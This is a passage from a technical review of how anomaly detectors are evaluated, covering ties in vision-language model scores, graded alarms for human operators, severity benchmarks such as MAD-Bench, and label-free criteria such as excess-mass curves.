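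The models used few of the extra values on finer rating scales, so many segments still had tied scores. Across the 69,634 segments of UCF-Crime, they gave an average of about 13.5 distinct answers when 91 ratings were available and 8.8 when 51 were. The AUROC of the decoded answers rose from 72.2 with yes-or-no to 80.4 with 51 values, then fell slightly to 79.7 with 91.

More distinct scores don't by themselves improve a ranking. Song and Lee ran one model on the yes-or-no question at two levels of numerical precision. The higher precision raised the number of distinct weighted scores on UCF-Crime from 137 to 65,885, but the AUROC rose only from 85.26 to 85.27. The 137 values evidently preserved nearly all the useful order. Ties harm the ranking when they group many anomalies with many normal cases, as a yes-or-no answer does, but splitting small groups further adds little.

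If a model's provider does not reveal the probabilities, a user could ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. Song and Lee simulated this on MVTec AD. The AUROC was 81.2 with 16 answers per image and 86.7 with 256, still below the 88.9 obtained from the probabilities directly.

### The AUROC of a flag

These gains partly reflect how AUROC treats flags. Suppose a flag has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, and consider a random anomaly and a random normal case. With probability d(1 − f), the flag marks only the anomaly, which earns full credit. With probability df + (1 − d)(1 − f), it gives both the same output, which earns half credit. Therefore

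AUROC = d(1 − f) + ½[df + (1 − d)(1 − f)] = (1 + d − f)/2.

In the earlier example with four faults and ten nominal observations, a threshold of 2.5 had a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. With these rates, the formula gives 0.775, the same value as counting pairs. The same formula defines balanced accuracy, the measure Xu and colleagues used for their robots.

The scores in that example had an AUROC of 0.875. The difference between a score and its flag is

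df(A₁ − ½) + (1 − d)(1 − f)(A₀ − ½),

where A₁ is the AUROC among the flagged observations alone and A₀ is the AUROC among the unflagged ones. In the example, the scores put five of the six flagged pairs and six of the eight unflagged pairs in the right order, so each group contributes 0.05. A score beats its flag whenever its order within the two groups is, on balance, better than a coin toss. Nearly any sensible score meets that condition, so anyone could have predicted that the weighted score would win on AUROC with yes-or-no answers. The size of the gain is more informative.

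Part of the gain came from a badly placed threshold. A cut-off of 0.5 is not necessarily right for a model's probability of "yes", so Song and Lee used the test labels to find the best threshold for each model. The table gives averages over the four models for the yes-or-no question.

| Benchmark | Flag at 0.5 | Flag at the best threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 69.6 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
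| VisA | 58.4 | 78.0 | 81.1 |
| UCF-Crime | 72.2 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| XD-Violence (average precision) | 49.4 | 54.8 | 69.0 |

Moving the threshold closed about 86% of the gap on the two image benchmarks, and 45% and 28% on the videos. These figures make the flags look somewhat better than they are, because choosing a threshold with the test labels also fits chance patterns in the test set, especially on the images, where each product category had its own threshold.

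The remaining gap could exist even if a flag led to equally good decisions. If normal and anomalous scores follow two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and the AUROC is 0.853, the best threshold produces a flag with an AUROC of 0.771. That loss of about eight points is close to the seven that remained on UCF-Crime. An operator who acts only at that threshold would make the same decisions with the flag as with the scores.

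### Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate

A comparison at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids this problem because it counts only how many anomalies each output detects within the same limit on false alarms. The order of cases within either side of the threshold doesn't affect the result. With a limit of 1%, averaged over all models and scales, the weighted score raised the detection rate from 34.9% to 61.4% on MVTec AD, from 19.7% to 42.0% on VisA, from 1.0% to 16.5% on UCF-Crime, and from 0.3% to 10.6% on XD-Violence.

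This is stronger evidence than the AUROC results, but it only supports keeping the score until engineers have chosen a threshold. A yes-or-no answer has only one threshold, and if it flags more than 1% of normal cases, the only way to respect the limit is to flag nothing. An engineer with the weighted scores can instead set the threshold to flag 1% of normal cases and send operators only the flag, which would detect just as many anomalies as the score. The gain therefore doesn't show that operators need to see the score.

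The image result is also less precise than the 1% false-alarm limit makes it seem. MVTec AD has 467 normal test images in 15 categories, or about 31 per category. A single false alarm would typically exceed the limit, so the detection rate is mostly the share of defective images that scored higher than every normal image.

There is weaker evidence that the weighted score can rank flagged cases well enough to help an operator decide which alarm to answer first. Among inputs with the answer "no", the score separated anomalies from normal cases with an AUROC between 71 and 89 for every model and benchmark. Among video frames with the answer "yes", the AUROC was between 47 and 73, and it was lower than among the "no" frames for every model on both video benchmarks. The score was better at finding anomalies that the models had missed than at separating true alarms from false ones.

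None of these models had learned from nominal data. They had general knowledge of images and text, and were asked about specific problems such as damage, contamination or violence. The owner of a detector trained on a turbine's healthy records would set the threshold from a calibration set, and so avoid the poor cut-off at 0.5. The loss from ties should carry over to such a detector, since it depends only on how a threshold groups the observations, but its size will vary with the detector.

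### How evaluators handle ties

Some evaluation software ranks cases that the detector scored equally. Song and Lee found that the original UCF-Crime code processes tied frames one at a time, so the AUROC it computes depends on their order. If τ is the share of anomalous-normal pairs with equal scores, the computed value can range from AUROC − τ/2 to AUROC + τ/2.

For the flag at 2.5 in the earlier example, 35% of the pairs are tied. Depending on how the tied cases are ordered, its AUROC of 0.775 could range from 0.60 to 0.95, and the top of that range exceeds the 0.875 of the scores the flag was made from. On UCF-Crime, the possible range was on average 31 points wide for decoded answers and 0.23 points for weighted scores. Evaluators can remove this dependence on order by moving all tied cases across the threshold together, which gives each tied pair half credit.

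Precision-recall curves can mislead in a similar way. They plot precision against recall (the detection rate), and some programs join the points with straight lines, starting from 100% precision at zero recall. The flag at 2.5 catches three of the four faults with 60% precision, and flagging everything catches all four with 29% precision. The flag's average precision is 0.52, but the area under the straight lines is 0.71 because the first line passes through precisions that no threshold on the flag can reach.

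Measuring the area under straight lines can reverse a comparison. When Song and Lee asked Qwen3-VL the yes-or-no question on XD-Violence, the decoded answers had an average precision of 50.7% and the weighted scores 70.3%. The decoded answers appeared better under the straight-line method, at 74.1% against 70.6%. With results averaged over the four models, decoded answers scored higher under that method on four of the seven scales on UCF-Crime and six of the seven on XD-Violence.

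### Graded alarms for human operators

Software can use every decimal of a score, but an operator has to notice an alarm, interpret it and act on it while doing other work. An alarm that shows several levels of certainty is called a likelihood alarm. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988. Their participants' main task was tracking, but they also had to judge whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system showed them how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily increase the demands on attention. But the experiment had only four participants, and the graded alarm outperformed the binary one only when the workload was high.

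Later results are mixed. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) lists six studies that found better performance with graded cues and two that did not. In one of the six (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), 60 people running a simulated chemical plant calculated and placed orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked a container of the finished product every eight seconds. Both the binary and graded systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. The binary system showed a red light for every alert, while the graded system split them into 16 red alarms, 14 of which were correct, and 52 less reliable amber warnings.

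Among the half of participants who could not check containers themselves, those with the binary system repaired 67% of the containers it flagged. Those with the graded system repaired 99% after a red alarm and 31% after an amber warning, and they made fewer wrong decisions overall.

The other half could click to see a picture that showed whether the container was faulty. People with the binary system checked 92% of its alerts, while those with the graded system checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms. Grading did not reduce errors in this half, because checking had already prevented most of them. But the graded system left people more time for their other work, and they placed more correct orders whether or not they could check. Outside the experiment, alarms are seldom so easy to verify and faults are much rarer.

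A later experiment from the same laboratory suggests a different explanation for the advantage. It used the same plant with 60 students, none of whom could check the containers, and 30% of the containers were faulty. Two of its four alarm systems were binary. The one with a low threshold was correct in 43% of its alarms, and the one with a higher threshold in 69%. The other two systems used the low threshold and divided their alerts into two or three levels.

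People told faulty containers from sound ones more accurately, and missed fewer faults, with the higher-threshold binary alarm than with any of the other three. By my calculation from the stated settings, this alarm alone would miss about eight of every 30 faults, while the low-threshold one would miss about one.

People ignored many alerts from the low-threshold alarm but almost always followed the stricter one, and this more than made up for the faults the stricter alarm missed.

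The three-level alert system outperformed the low-threshold binary alarm, but the two-level system's advantage was not statistically significant. Ten of the 14 people who used the three-level system ignored most of the lowest warnings, effectively raising the threshold themselves. The number of correct orders did not differ among the four systems. As with the vision-language models, some of the apparent benefit of grading came from comparing it with a binary flag set at a poor threshold.

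Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from graded output when people could also judge the evidence for themselves. Participants decided whether a pattern of dots, split about 52 to 48, was mostly blue or mostly orange. A computer aid that was right 93% of the time showed its answer first. In two experiments, with 40 and 36 people, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In another, with 37 people, it showed only the colour.

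Sensitivity was measured as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a Gaussian distribution. The aid raised people's d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 when it showed a number and by 0.55 when it did not. People using either kind of aid were correct about 90% of the time, and they would have been correct more often if they had copied the aid.

Grading could have helped only a little in this experiment. People had a d′ of about 2 on their own and the aid had a d′ of 3, so an ideal combination of the two would reach √(2² + 3²) = 3.6, or about 96% correct. Ideal use of the aid's colour judgement alone would reach about 3.3, or 95%, so the number could add at most about 0.3 to d′. When Bartlett and McCarley compared the first two experiments, the 95% interval for the difference ran from an advantage of 0.27 for the graded aid to one of 0.41 for the binary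 aid. The data are therefore compatible both with no benefit from the number and with most of the possible gain.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, presented an automated aid's confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, words, or words with a visual display. Participants performed similarly with all five formats, and well below the ideal. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) also found that its 127 participants consistently made less than optimal use of a diagnostic aid.

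Hedged wording can do harm. In each of four experiments in *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 36 to 39 people who were not medical experts searched 300 mammograms for simulated cancers. They missed fewer cancers when a computer message said "Cancer Present" than when it said "Cancer Likely", provided that the message appeared only on suspicious images. It appeared on 20 of the 30 images with a cancer and 90 of the 270 without, so only 18% of the marked images had a cancer, and even "likely" overstated the risk. Each system had only two outputs, so the experiments tested the wording of a flag, not the value of extra levels. But the lower levels of a likelihood alarm are also hedged messages, so adding them may lead people to miss more faults at those levels.

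## Benchmarks with severity labels

Operators who see a graded alarm are likely to treat a higher grade as a worse fault, but the alarms in the experiments above were graded by how certain a fault was, not how severe. Nominal data do not determine how severe a fault is, though higher scores might still go with worse faults often enough to be useful. Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this directly, using a benchmark called MAD-Bench, in *Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?*.

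### Six image datasets with graded anomalies

In MAD-Bench, detectors train on normal images only. The test images include normal ones and anomalies sorted into levels.

| Normal images | Anomaly levels, mildest first |
|---|---|
| Dogs of one breed | Other breeds, cats, birds, flowers |
| Products and materials from MVTec AD (14 categories) | Minor, moderate and severe economic impact |
| Products from VisA (9 categories) | Minor, moderate and severe economic impact |
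| Healthy retinas | Four stages of diabetic retinopathy |
| Healthy chest X-rays | Six grades of lung damage from COVID-19 |
| Healthy skin | Benign, precancerous and cancerous lesions |

The retina and X-ray images already had severity grades. For the other four datasets, Cao and colleagues chose a level for each class of defect, disease or animal and left out classes they found ambiguous. Every defect of one type on one product therefore has the same level, whatever its size. The dog images show only whether scores follow dissimilarity as people see it. They do not really test severity, because a flower is less like a golden retriever than a cat is but is not a worse fault.

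Cao and colleagues tested ten detectors trained on normal images. Three use reconstruction error. Two, RD4AD and RRD, train a "student" network to reproduce another network's features on normal images, then score a new image by how poorly the student reproduces its features. PatchCore and PNI compare image features with a stored collection of normal ones, much as a nearest-neighbour detector does. CFLOW-AD fits a normalizing flow to image features, and the other two, IGD and SPR, also model the normal data.

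The evaluation also included four language models that accept images: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model received three normal images and one test image and gave a score from 0 to 100. The prompt described the severity scale, which for skin images assigned 1 to 30 to benign lesions, 31 to 70 to possible precancers and 71 to 100 to likely cancers. The ten conventional detectors received no such description.

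### The C-index and Kendall's tau-b

The C-index extends AUROC to several severity levels. It is the share of pairs with different severity in which the more severe case has the higher score. Ties evidently count half, because a model that gave every capsule image the same score got 0.5. Normal images count as the lowest level, so the pairs compare normal images with anomalies as well as mild anomalies with severe ones.

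The earlier example with ten nominal observations and four faults shows how much this matters. Suppose the faults that scored 1.8 and 3.0 are severe and those that scored 4.5 and 9.0 are mild. The detector then scores every severe fault below both mild ones. The C-index is still 35/44 = 0.80, because 35 of the 40 pairs of a fault and a nominal observation are in the right order and only four pairs compare a mild fault with a severe one. Swapping the severities makes the order among faults perfect but raises the C-index only to 39/44 = 0.89.

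Kendall's tau-b uses the same pairs but also takes account of ties. If P pairs are in the right order and Q in the wrong order, with Tₛ pairs tied only on score and Tᵥ tied only on severity, then

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + Tₛ)(P + Q + Tᵥ)).

This measure runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 only if all cases of the same severity have identical scores. In the example, it is 0.41 when the severe faults score below the mild ones and 0.54 when the order is reversed.

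The requirement for identical scores favours coarse outputs. In the dog dataset, which has 500 test images per level, a score that ordered every pair correctly without ties would have a tau-b of only 0.89. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded that limit, averaging 0.93 and 0.94, because they repeated the same few numbers. A language model's lead on tau-b therefore partly reflects its coarser scores, so the C-index gives a fairer comparison with conventional detectors.

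### Results by domain

The best conventional detector had a C-index between 0.80 and 0.90 on the dog dataset, the skin dataset and both industrial datasets. The best results were only 0.66 on retinas and 0.67 on chest X-rays.

The detectors did poorly on these two medical datasets for different reasons. On retinas, they could barely detect mild disease. PNI, the strongest conventional detector there, separated healthy eyes from the first stage of retinopathy no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48). Its scores did rise with severity once the disease was visible, with an AUROC of 0.67 for the third stage and 0.80 for the fourth. On X-rays, PNI detected even the mildest grade fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85, and the most severe only slightly better, at 0.92. Its scores distinguished abnormal lungs from healthy ones but gave little indication of how much of the lung was affected.

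Language models did better than conventional detectors on most datasets. The average C-index was 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.76 for RRD, the best conventional detector. GPT-4o-mini roughly equalled RRD, and Claude 3 Haiku scored much lower, at 0.67. On X-rays, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.81. The exception was VisA, where GPT-4o scored 0.78 and RD4AD scored 0.90.

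All four language models date from 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) presented the benchmark again at a computer-vision workshop under the same title, with the same models and result tables. The figures therefore show what a description of severity added for models from 2024, but they are weak evidence about current ones.

Normal examples also helped the language models. Without the three normal images, GPT-4o's average C-index fell from 0.81 to 0.66, and its score on X-rays fell to chance. Its score on dogs rose slightly, presumably because the model had already learned in training what a golden retriever looks like.

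### The correlation of 0.973

Cao and colleagues also asked whether detectors that are good at finding anomalies are good at ranking them. They ordered the 14 detectors by average AUROC and by average C-index and found a rank correlation of 0.973. (Their ranking mistakenly ties two detectors whose averages differ, and correcting this gives 0.965.) The high correlation is much weaker evidence that deviation scores follow severity than it appears to be.

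The correlation compares detectors with one another. It doesn't measure how closely any detector's scores follow severity. It is also partly built into the C-index, which is a weighted average:

C = w·A + (1 − w)·B.

Here A is the AUROC, B is the share of correctly ordered pairs among anomalies of different severity, and w is the share of pairs that include a normal image. If every detector ordered the anomalies at random, B would always be 0.5 and C would depend only on A, so the rankings of detectors by A and by C would be identical on any one dataset. A correlation near 1 is therefore possible even if the scores contain no information about severity.

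The skin images show how large this effect can be. The test set has 500 normal images, 642 benign lesions, 327 precancerous ones and 500 cancers. (The main text of the article gives 652 benign lesions, but only 642 fits the stated total.) There are 500 × 1,469 = 734,500 pairs of a normal image and a lesion, and 694,434 pairs of lesions from different levels. A detector that found every lesion but ranked the lesions at random would have a C-index of

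(734,500 + 694,434/2) / 1,428,934 = 0.757.

Either count of benign lesions gives 0.76. CFLOW-AD reached 0.726, PatchCore 0.766 and RRD 0.825, and all three detected lesions almost perfectly. Solving for B gives 0.44 for CFLOW-AD, 0.52 for PatchCore and 0.64 for RRD. CFLOW-AD scored the more dangerous of two lesions lower slightly more often than not, PatchCore was close to chance, and only RRD was clearly better than chance.

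Even the near-perfect detection is somewhat suspect. The images of healthy skin and lesions came from different collections, so a detector could have separated them partly by differences in how they were photographed.

The same calculation is possible for every dataset. The table shows the C-index that perfect detection with random order would give, the reported C-index, and B for anomalies alone. For MVTec AD and VisA, the figures are averages over product categories.

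| Dataset | Perfect detection, random order | RRD, reported | RRD, anomalies only | GPT-4o, reported | GPT-4o, anomalies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| MVTec AD | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| VisA | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Retinas | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Skin | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

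RRD had its highest C-index on VisA, but about three-quarters of the pairs there include a normal image. It ordered anomalies best on the dog images, where "severity" means dissimilarity. On the five datasets where severity reflects real consequences, it ordered between 54% and 68% of the anomaly pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o had a low C-index on VisA because it failed to detect some defects, but it ranked the anomalies there slightly better than RRD did.

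Averages also hide cases where the order was backwards. On MVTec AD's screws, PatchCore, PNI, RD4AD and RRD all detected defects with an AUROC above 0.98. But when two defective screws differed in severity, these methods gave the worse one the higher score only 11% to 17% of the time.

Better detectors still tend to rank anomalies by severity more accurately. Across the dog, retina, X-ray and skin images together, the rank correlation between AUROC and the C-index is 0.94, and it falls to about 0.85 when B replaces the C-index. Some detectors are poor at both detection and ranking. But the relation can disappear within a single dataset. On the skin images, the correlation between AUROC and B for the ten conventional detectors is about −0.3, which is compatible with no relation given so few detectors.

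Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting the mildest anomalies as normal at test time, as a clinic might do with harmless moles. Performance fell on most datasets because many detectors gave mild and serious anomalies similarly high scores, though GPT-4o's performance stayed about the same on several of these datasets. Performance rose on retinal images because the detectors had already been treating mild disease as normal.

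### Large defects and costly defects

Defect size explains some of the wrong rankings. Reconstruction error sums squared differences over all pixels, so a faint stain that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.2 each contributes 40, while a sharp hairline crack that changes 50 pixels by 0.6 each contributes 18. The stain scores higher even though the crack may be the defect that ruins the product.

To test for this bias, Cao and colleagues measured the area of each defect in the two industrial datasets and defined a second set of severity levels by area alone. Every detector's deviation scores followed these levels more closely than the ones based on economic impact, as measured by the C-index. On MVTec AD, PatchCore's C-index rose from 0.80 to 0.87 and PNI's from 0.79 to 0.89.

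They concluded that language models have less of this bias. That holds on VisA, where GPT-4o's C-index barely changed, but on MVTec AD its C-index rose by 5.5 points, close to PatchCore's 6.8.

The bias does no harm where larger defects are worse, as with many surface scratches. It is dangerous for defects like a severed wire, which covers few pixels but can disable a device. The results on VisA fit this pattern. RRD ordered 86% to 95% of the defect pairs correctly on capsules, chewing gum and a fried snack, but only 38% to 62% on three kinds of circuit board.

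Image quality can also affect how well models rank anomalies by severity. Random noise lowered RRD's C-index on skin images from 0.82 to 0.48 and GPT-4o's from 0.86 to 0.55. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models treated the noise as defects. A failing camera could have the same effect in a monitoring system.

### How people rate surprise and severity

A detector might rank severity poorly because it measures unusualness badly, or because unusual things are often harmless. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol et al., 2025) provides data that help separate these explanations. It contains 309 photographs and screenshots of real anomalies from internet forums, including a forum about unsafe workplaces. Three people rated each anomaly from 1 to 5 for severity, from no need for action to a need for immediate action, and for surprise, from common to extremely rare.

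The two ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52. If they followed a joint Gaussian distribution, the more surprising of two anomalies would also be the more severe about 68% of the time. This is close to RRD's results on retinas, skin and VisA. So even a detector that measured surprise exactly as people do would often rank the less severe anomaly first.

This figure depends on the pictures coming from forums, where people post what is odd enough to share. A power station produces different anomalies. The raters also disagreed somewhat about severity (their rank correlation was 0.65), which limits how well any score could match their ratings.

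Some recent work has severity labels but does not use them to test whether scores rise with severity. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compares ways to find suspicious behaviour in security logs, using scenarios that its researchers had graded from 0 to 5. For the binary evaluation, they counted grades 0 and 1 as normal and 2 to 5 as anomalous, so a detector gets the same credit for catching a borderline case of grade 2 as for catching the most serious attack.

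### Training severity into the score

One response to these results is to change the score so that it reflects severity, using knowledge from outside the nominal data. *Severity-Regularized Deep Support Vector Data Description with Application to Intrusion Detection* (2025) does this with labelled anomalies. It starts from Deep SVDD, which encloses the nominal data in a sphere, and trains the network to minimise

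R² + (1/νN) Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ² − R²) + Σₖ (Ωₖ/Mₖ) Σⱼ max(0, mₖ + R² − dⱼ²),

plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. R is the sphere's radius and d is an observation's distance from its centre. The second term penalises the N normal records that fall outside. The third penalises each of the Mₖ labelled anomalies of type k until it lies beyond the sphere by a margin mₖ. An engineer gives the more harmful types a larger weight Ωₖ.

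In a simulation, the researchers placed the severe anomalies on average a little closer to the centre of the normal data than the mild ones, so distance alone would rank them wrongly. Ordinary Deep SVDD drew a boundary so wide that it enclosed some severe anomalies. With a weight of 5 for severe anomalies and 2 for mild ones, the boundary tightened where the severe anomalies lay.

This improves the detection of severe anomalies, but it does not make the score a measure of severity. An anomaly incurs no penalty once it is beyond its margin, and the simulation used a margin of 0.5 for both types. If R² = 1, a severe anomaly with a squared distance of 1.6 and a mild one with a squared distance of 9 both incur no penalty, though the mild one scores far higher. Larger margins for more severe types would push those anomalies further out, but would not limit how high mild ones can score.

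Ordinal grading trains a model directly on the order of the grades. *MAOL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades manufacturing defects as acceptable, marginal, no good or grossly bad. Its network computes one severity score for each defect, and the grade is how many of three thresholds the score passes. The thresholds vary by defect type, because a size that is acceptable for one type may not be for another.

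The method graded 93.5% of 554 validation defects correctly when given their exact outlines. Hand-written rules based on features such as size, shape and contrast graded 56% correctly, and always choosing the most common grade would have been right 43% of the time. The features are still informative, since adding them to an ordinal network that relied on another program to locate the defects raised its accuracy from 56% to 73%. However, a model seems to need labelled examples to learn how these features relate to severity for each type of defect. The figures for the full method are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the best version of the model on the same validation images.

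The drawback of these methods is that they need labeled anomalies. Wang and colleagues trained on 1,992 graded defects, and the severity-weighted version of Deep SVDD needs examples of every anomaly type it weights. A turbine that has never failed provides no such examples, and even a large set of labels contains no severity information about a new kind of fault.

Language models use general knowledge and a written severity scale in place of the labels. This can work for familiar objects, but nobody can check the results without faults graded by severity. A written scale doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the same skin lesion scale as GPT-4o but ordered only 57% of lesion pairs correctly, fewer than RRD. Decoded answers also produce many tied scores.

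A prompt that mentions severity may not measure it. Song and Lee asked models to rate "anomaly severity" on a scale whose top value meant "clearly anomalous or defective", which describes certainty more than harm. Gu and colleagues found that asking about more severity thresholds improved their detector's ranking of video clips, and that a moderate number of thresholds gave most of the gain. The thresholds made the detector better at finding anomalies, but this doesn't show that it ranked the most severe ones first.

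### Judging severity separately

Alternatively, the deviation score can remain a measure of unusualness, while a person or a second model judges the severity of whatever it flags. The nominal data are then used only to measure unusualness, which they are suited to, and any false-alarm guarantee for the flag remains valid. An engineer can also revise the severity ratings of faults without retraining the detector. Cao and colleagues suggest such a system, with a conventional detector to find the anomalies and a language model to grade them.

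In industrial image inspection, detecting defects and grading their severity are already treated as separate tasks. *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (2026) describes a competition with one track for finding defects and another for assigning them one of four industry-standard grades. The second track had its own set of more than 2,600 graded images.

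Separating detection from grading adds a second step that can go wrong, and errors in the first step can cause errors in the second. When Wang and colleagues took the location of each defect from a detection program instead of a human annotator, the accuracy of their grades fell from 93.5% to 84.8%. The accuracy of a simpler ordinal method fell from 81% to 56%, and that of the hand-written rules fell to 30%, worse than always choosing the most common grade. In one case the detection program split one defect into several boxes, and every method graded it wrongly.

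The second step also takes time for every alarm, and a crew that can inspect only two machines a day must still choose which to examine first. If the crew ranks them by deviation score, it is again assuming that larger deviations mean worse faults. The second step is also not applied to faults that the detector misses, such as a loosening vane that barely changes a pressure reading.

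## Evaluation from nominal and unlabelled data

Testing whether a score ranks faults by severity requires examples of faults with known severity, and computing an AUROC requires at least some known faults. The owner of a turbine that has never failed has no such examples, but still has to choose a detector and its settings, such as the number of neighbours or the kernel width.

An engineer can use held-out nominal data to estimate how often a detector raises false alarms. If it flags 50 of 1,000 independent healthy readings, its false-alarm rate is about 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The engineer can also check whether the scores are stable by training the detector on two different periods and comparing how the two versions rank the same held-out readings.

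Neither check measures how well a detector finds faults. A detector that scores every reading 0 has perfectly stable scores and no false alarms, but it detects no faults. To learn anything about detection, an evaluator has to make assumptions about faults or use new data that may contain some.

### Mass-volume and excess-mass curves

One possible assumption is that a fault is equally likely to produce any reading. A good detector then accepts as small a region of readings as possible, so that few faults pass as normal. At a threshold u, this region contains the readings with S(x) ≤ u. Its mass is the share of nominal readings inside it, and its volume is its length for one sensor or its area for two.

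The mass-volume curve, with which Clémençon and Thomas define an optimal score, gives the volume MV(α) of the region that contains a share α of the nominal data. A lower curve is better. Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015), in *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves*, proposed an alternative that charges a price t for each unit of volume:

EM(t) = maximum over u of [mass(u) − t · volume(u)].

Here a higher curve is better.

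Suppose a sensor's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 2 when a machine idles and between 10 and 12 under full load, and the machine spends half its time in each state. One detector scores a reading by its distance from the overall mean, 6, and another by its distance from the centre of the nearer state, 1 or 11. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first accepts everything from 0.1 to 11.9, a volume of 11.8. The second accepts 0.05 to 1.95 and 10.05 to 11.95, a total volume of 3.8.

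With a penalty of 0.05 per unit volume, each detector's excess mass is largest when it passes all nominal readings. This maximum is 1 − 0.05 × 12 = 0.4 for the mean detector and 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8 for the two-state detector. The two-state detector scores better on both criteria, although the false-alarm rates are identical.

The same comparison is possible with artificial outliers. If an evaluator scatters them evenly from −4 to 16, a range of length 20, the share that passes is the volume divided by 20. The mean detector catches 41% of them and the two-state detector 81%. Taking all thresholds together,

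AUROC = 1 − (area under the mass-volume curve) / (total volume).

The mass-volume curve is 8 + 4α for the mean detector and 4α for the two-state detector. The areas under the curves are 10 and 2, so the AUROCs are 0.50 and 0.90. The common practice of testing detectors on uniform artificial outliers is therefore equivalent to comparing their mass-volume curves, as Goix points out in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (2016).

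The result, like a minimum-volume set, depends on the choice of variables. A region that starts at zero vibration power can be short in raw units but is infinitely long in decibels.

If nominal readings have no upper limit, the mass-volume curve can rise to infinity as α approaches 1, whereas the area under the excess-mass curve stays finite. Goix and colleagues proved that when a score is learned by maximising excess mass, the bound on its error shrinks like 1/√n with n training records, compared with 1/n^(1/4) in earlier work on the mass-volume curve. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data instead of 16 times.

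### Volume estimates in many dimensions

With several variables, evaluators usually estimate a region's volume by scattering random points over a box and counting how many fall inside the region. This method fails as the number of variables grows. If a detector's region spans half the range of each of a turbine's 24 parameters, it fills only about one part in 17 million (2²⁴) of the box. A million random points would probably all miss it, giving an estimated volume of zero. A region ten times as large would also get an estimate of zero more often than not. Both detectors would then seem to catch every artificial outlier, and the evaluator could not tell which was better.

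Goix proposed working with a few variables at a time. An evaluator picks five at random, trains a detector on those alone and computes its curve in five dimensions. The evaluator does this for 50 random draws and averages the results. This makes the volumes manageable, but it evaluates the algorithm in general instead of the particular detector the owner would install. It also misses faults that appear only in a relation among more than five variables.

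Goix tested the approach on twelve datasets with known anomalies, computing volumes in the full space for the five datasets with few variables. The detectors were a one-class support vector machine, an isolation forest and the local outlier factor, all trained on nominal data, which gives 36 pairwise comparisons across the datasets. Excess mass ranked the two detectors in the same order as AUROC in 28 comparisons (78%), and mass-volume did so in 27 (75%). Random ordering would match AUROC in 18 on average. Excess mass also ranked the detector with the highest AUROC first on nine of the twelve datasets.

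Goix's conclusion that "we (almost) do not need labels" to evaluate detectors on continuous data is too strong for a test with three algorithms, and one of the failures was serious. On satellite data about diseased trees, both criteria ranked the one-class support vector machine first. Its AUROC was 0.325, so it usually scored a diseased tree as more normal than a healthy one. The local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.698 but the worst excess mass of the three. Goix suggests that the diseased trees formed a cluster close to the healthy ones, rather than being scattered evenly through space.

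### Separability, agreement and pseudo-labels

Other criteria use a batch of unlabelled observations, which may contain real faults, instead of assuming that faults are uniformly distributed. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2021) describes and compares several of these criteria.

IREOS, a criterion from 2015, assumes that an outlier is easy to separate from everything else. For each observation j, it trains a classifier to distinguish that observation from all the others and records how well the separation works as a number pⱼ. It then converts the detector's scores into weights wⱼ that are close to zero for ordinary observations, and computes

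Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

averaged over several settings of the classifier. A detector does well if its highest scores go to the observations that are easiest to separate.

This can fail when faults resemble one another. Suppose a batch contains twelve nearly identical vane failures and a few harmless but isolated readings. Each failure is hard to separate from the other eleven, so it might have a separability of 0.2, while the harmless readings have 0.9. A detector that put all its weight on the harmless readings would then score higher than one that found the vane failures, 0.9 to 0.2. IREOS can allow for such clumps, but the user has to supply their size.

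Cluster-quality criteria use only a detector's scores. They split the scores into a high group and a low group, and rate the detector highly if each group is compact and the two are far apart. This assumes that a good detector leaves a clear gap between anomalies and normal cases. But as Ma and colleagues note, a detector that assigned scores of 0 and 1 at random would be rated excellent. The same flaw makes these criteria useless for comparing graded and binary outputs, because converting a graded score into a flag removes all variation within the two groups, which improves the result even if the flag has lost useful information.

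Consensus criteria compare detectors with one another. The simplest, model centrality, chooses the detector whose ranking agrees best on average with the others. This makes sense if good detectors tend to agree while bad ones err in different ways. It fails if most candidates share a weakness. For example, if a fault breaks the correlation between two sensors, many isolation forests could produce similar rankings that all miss it, and model centrality would choose one of them over the single nearest-neighbour detector that caught it.

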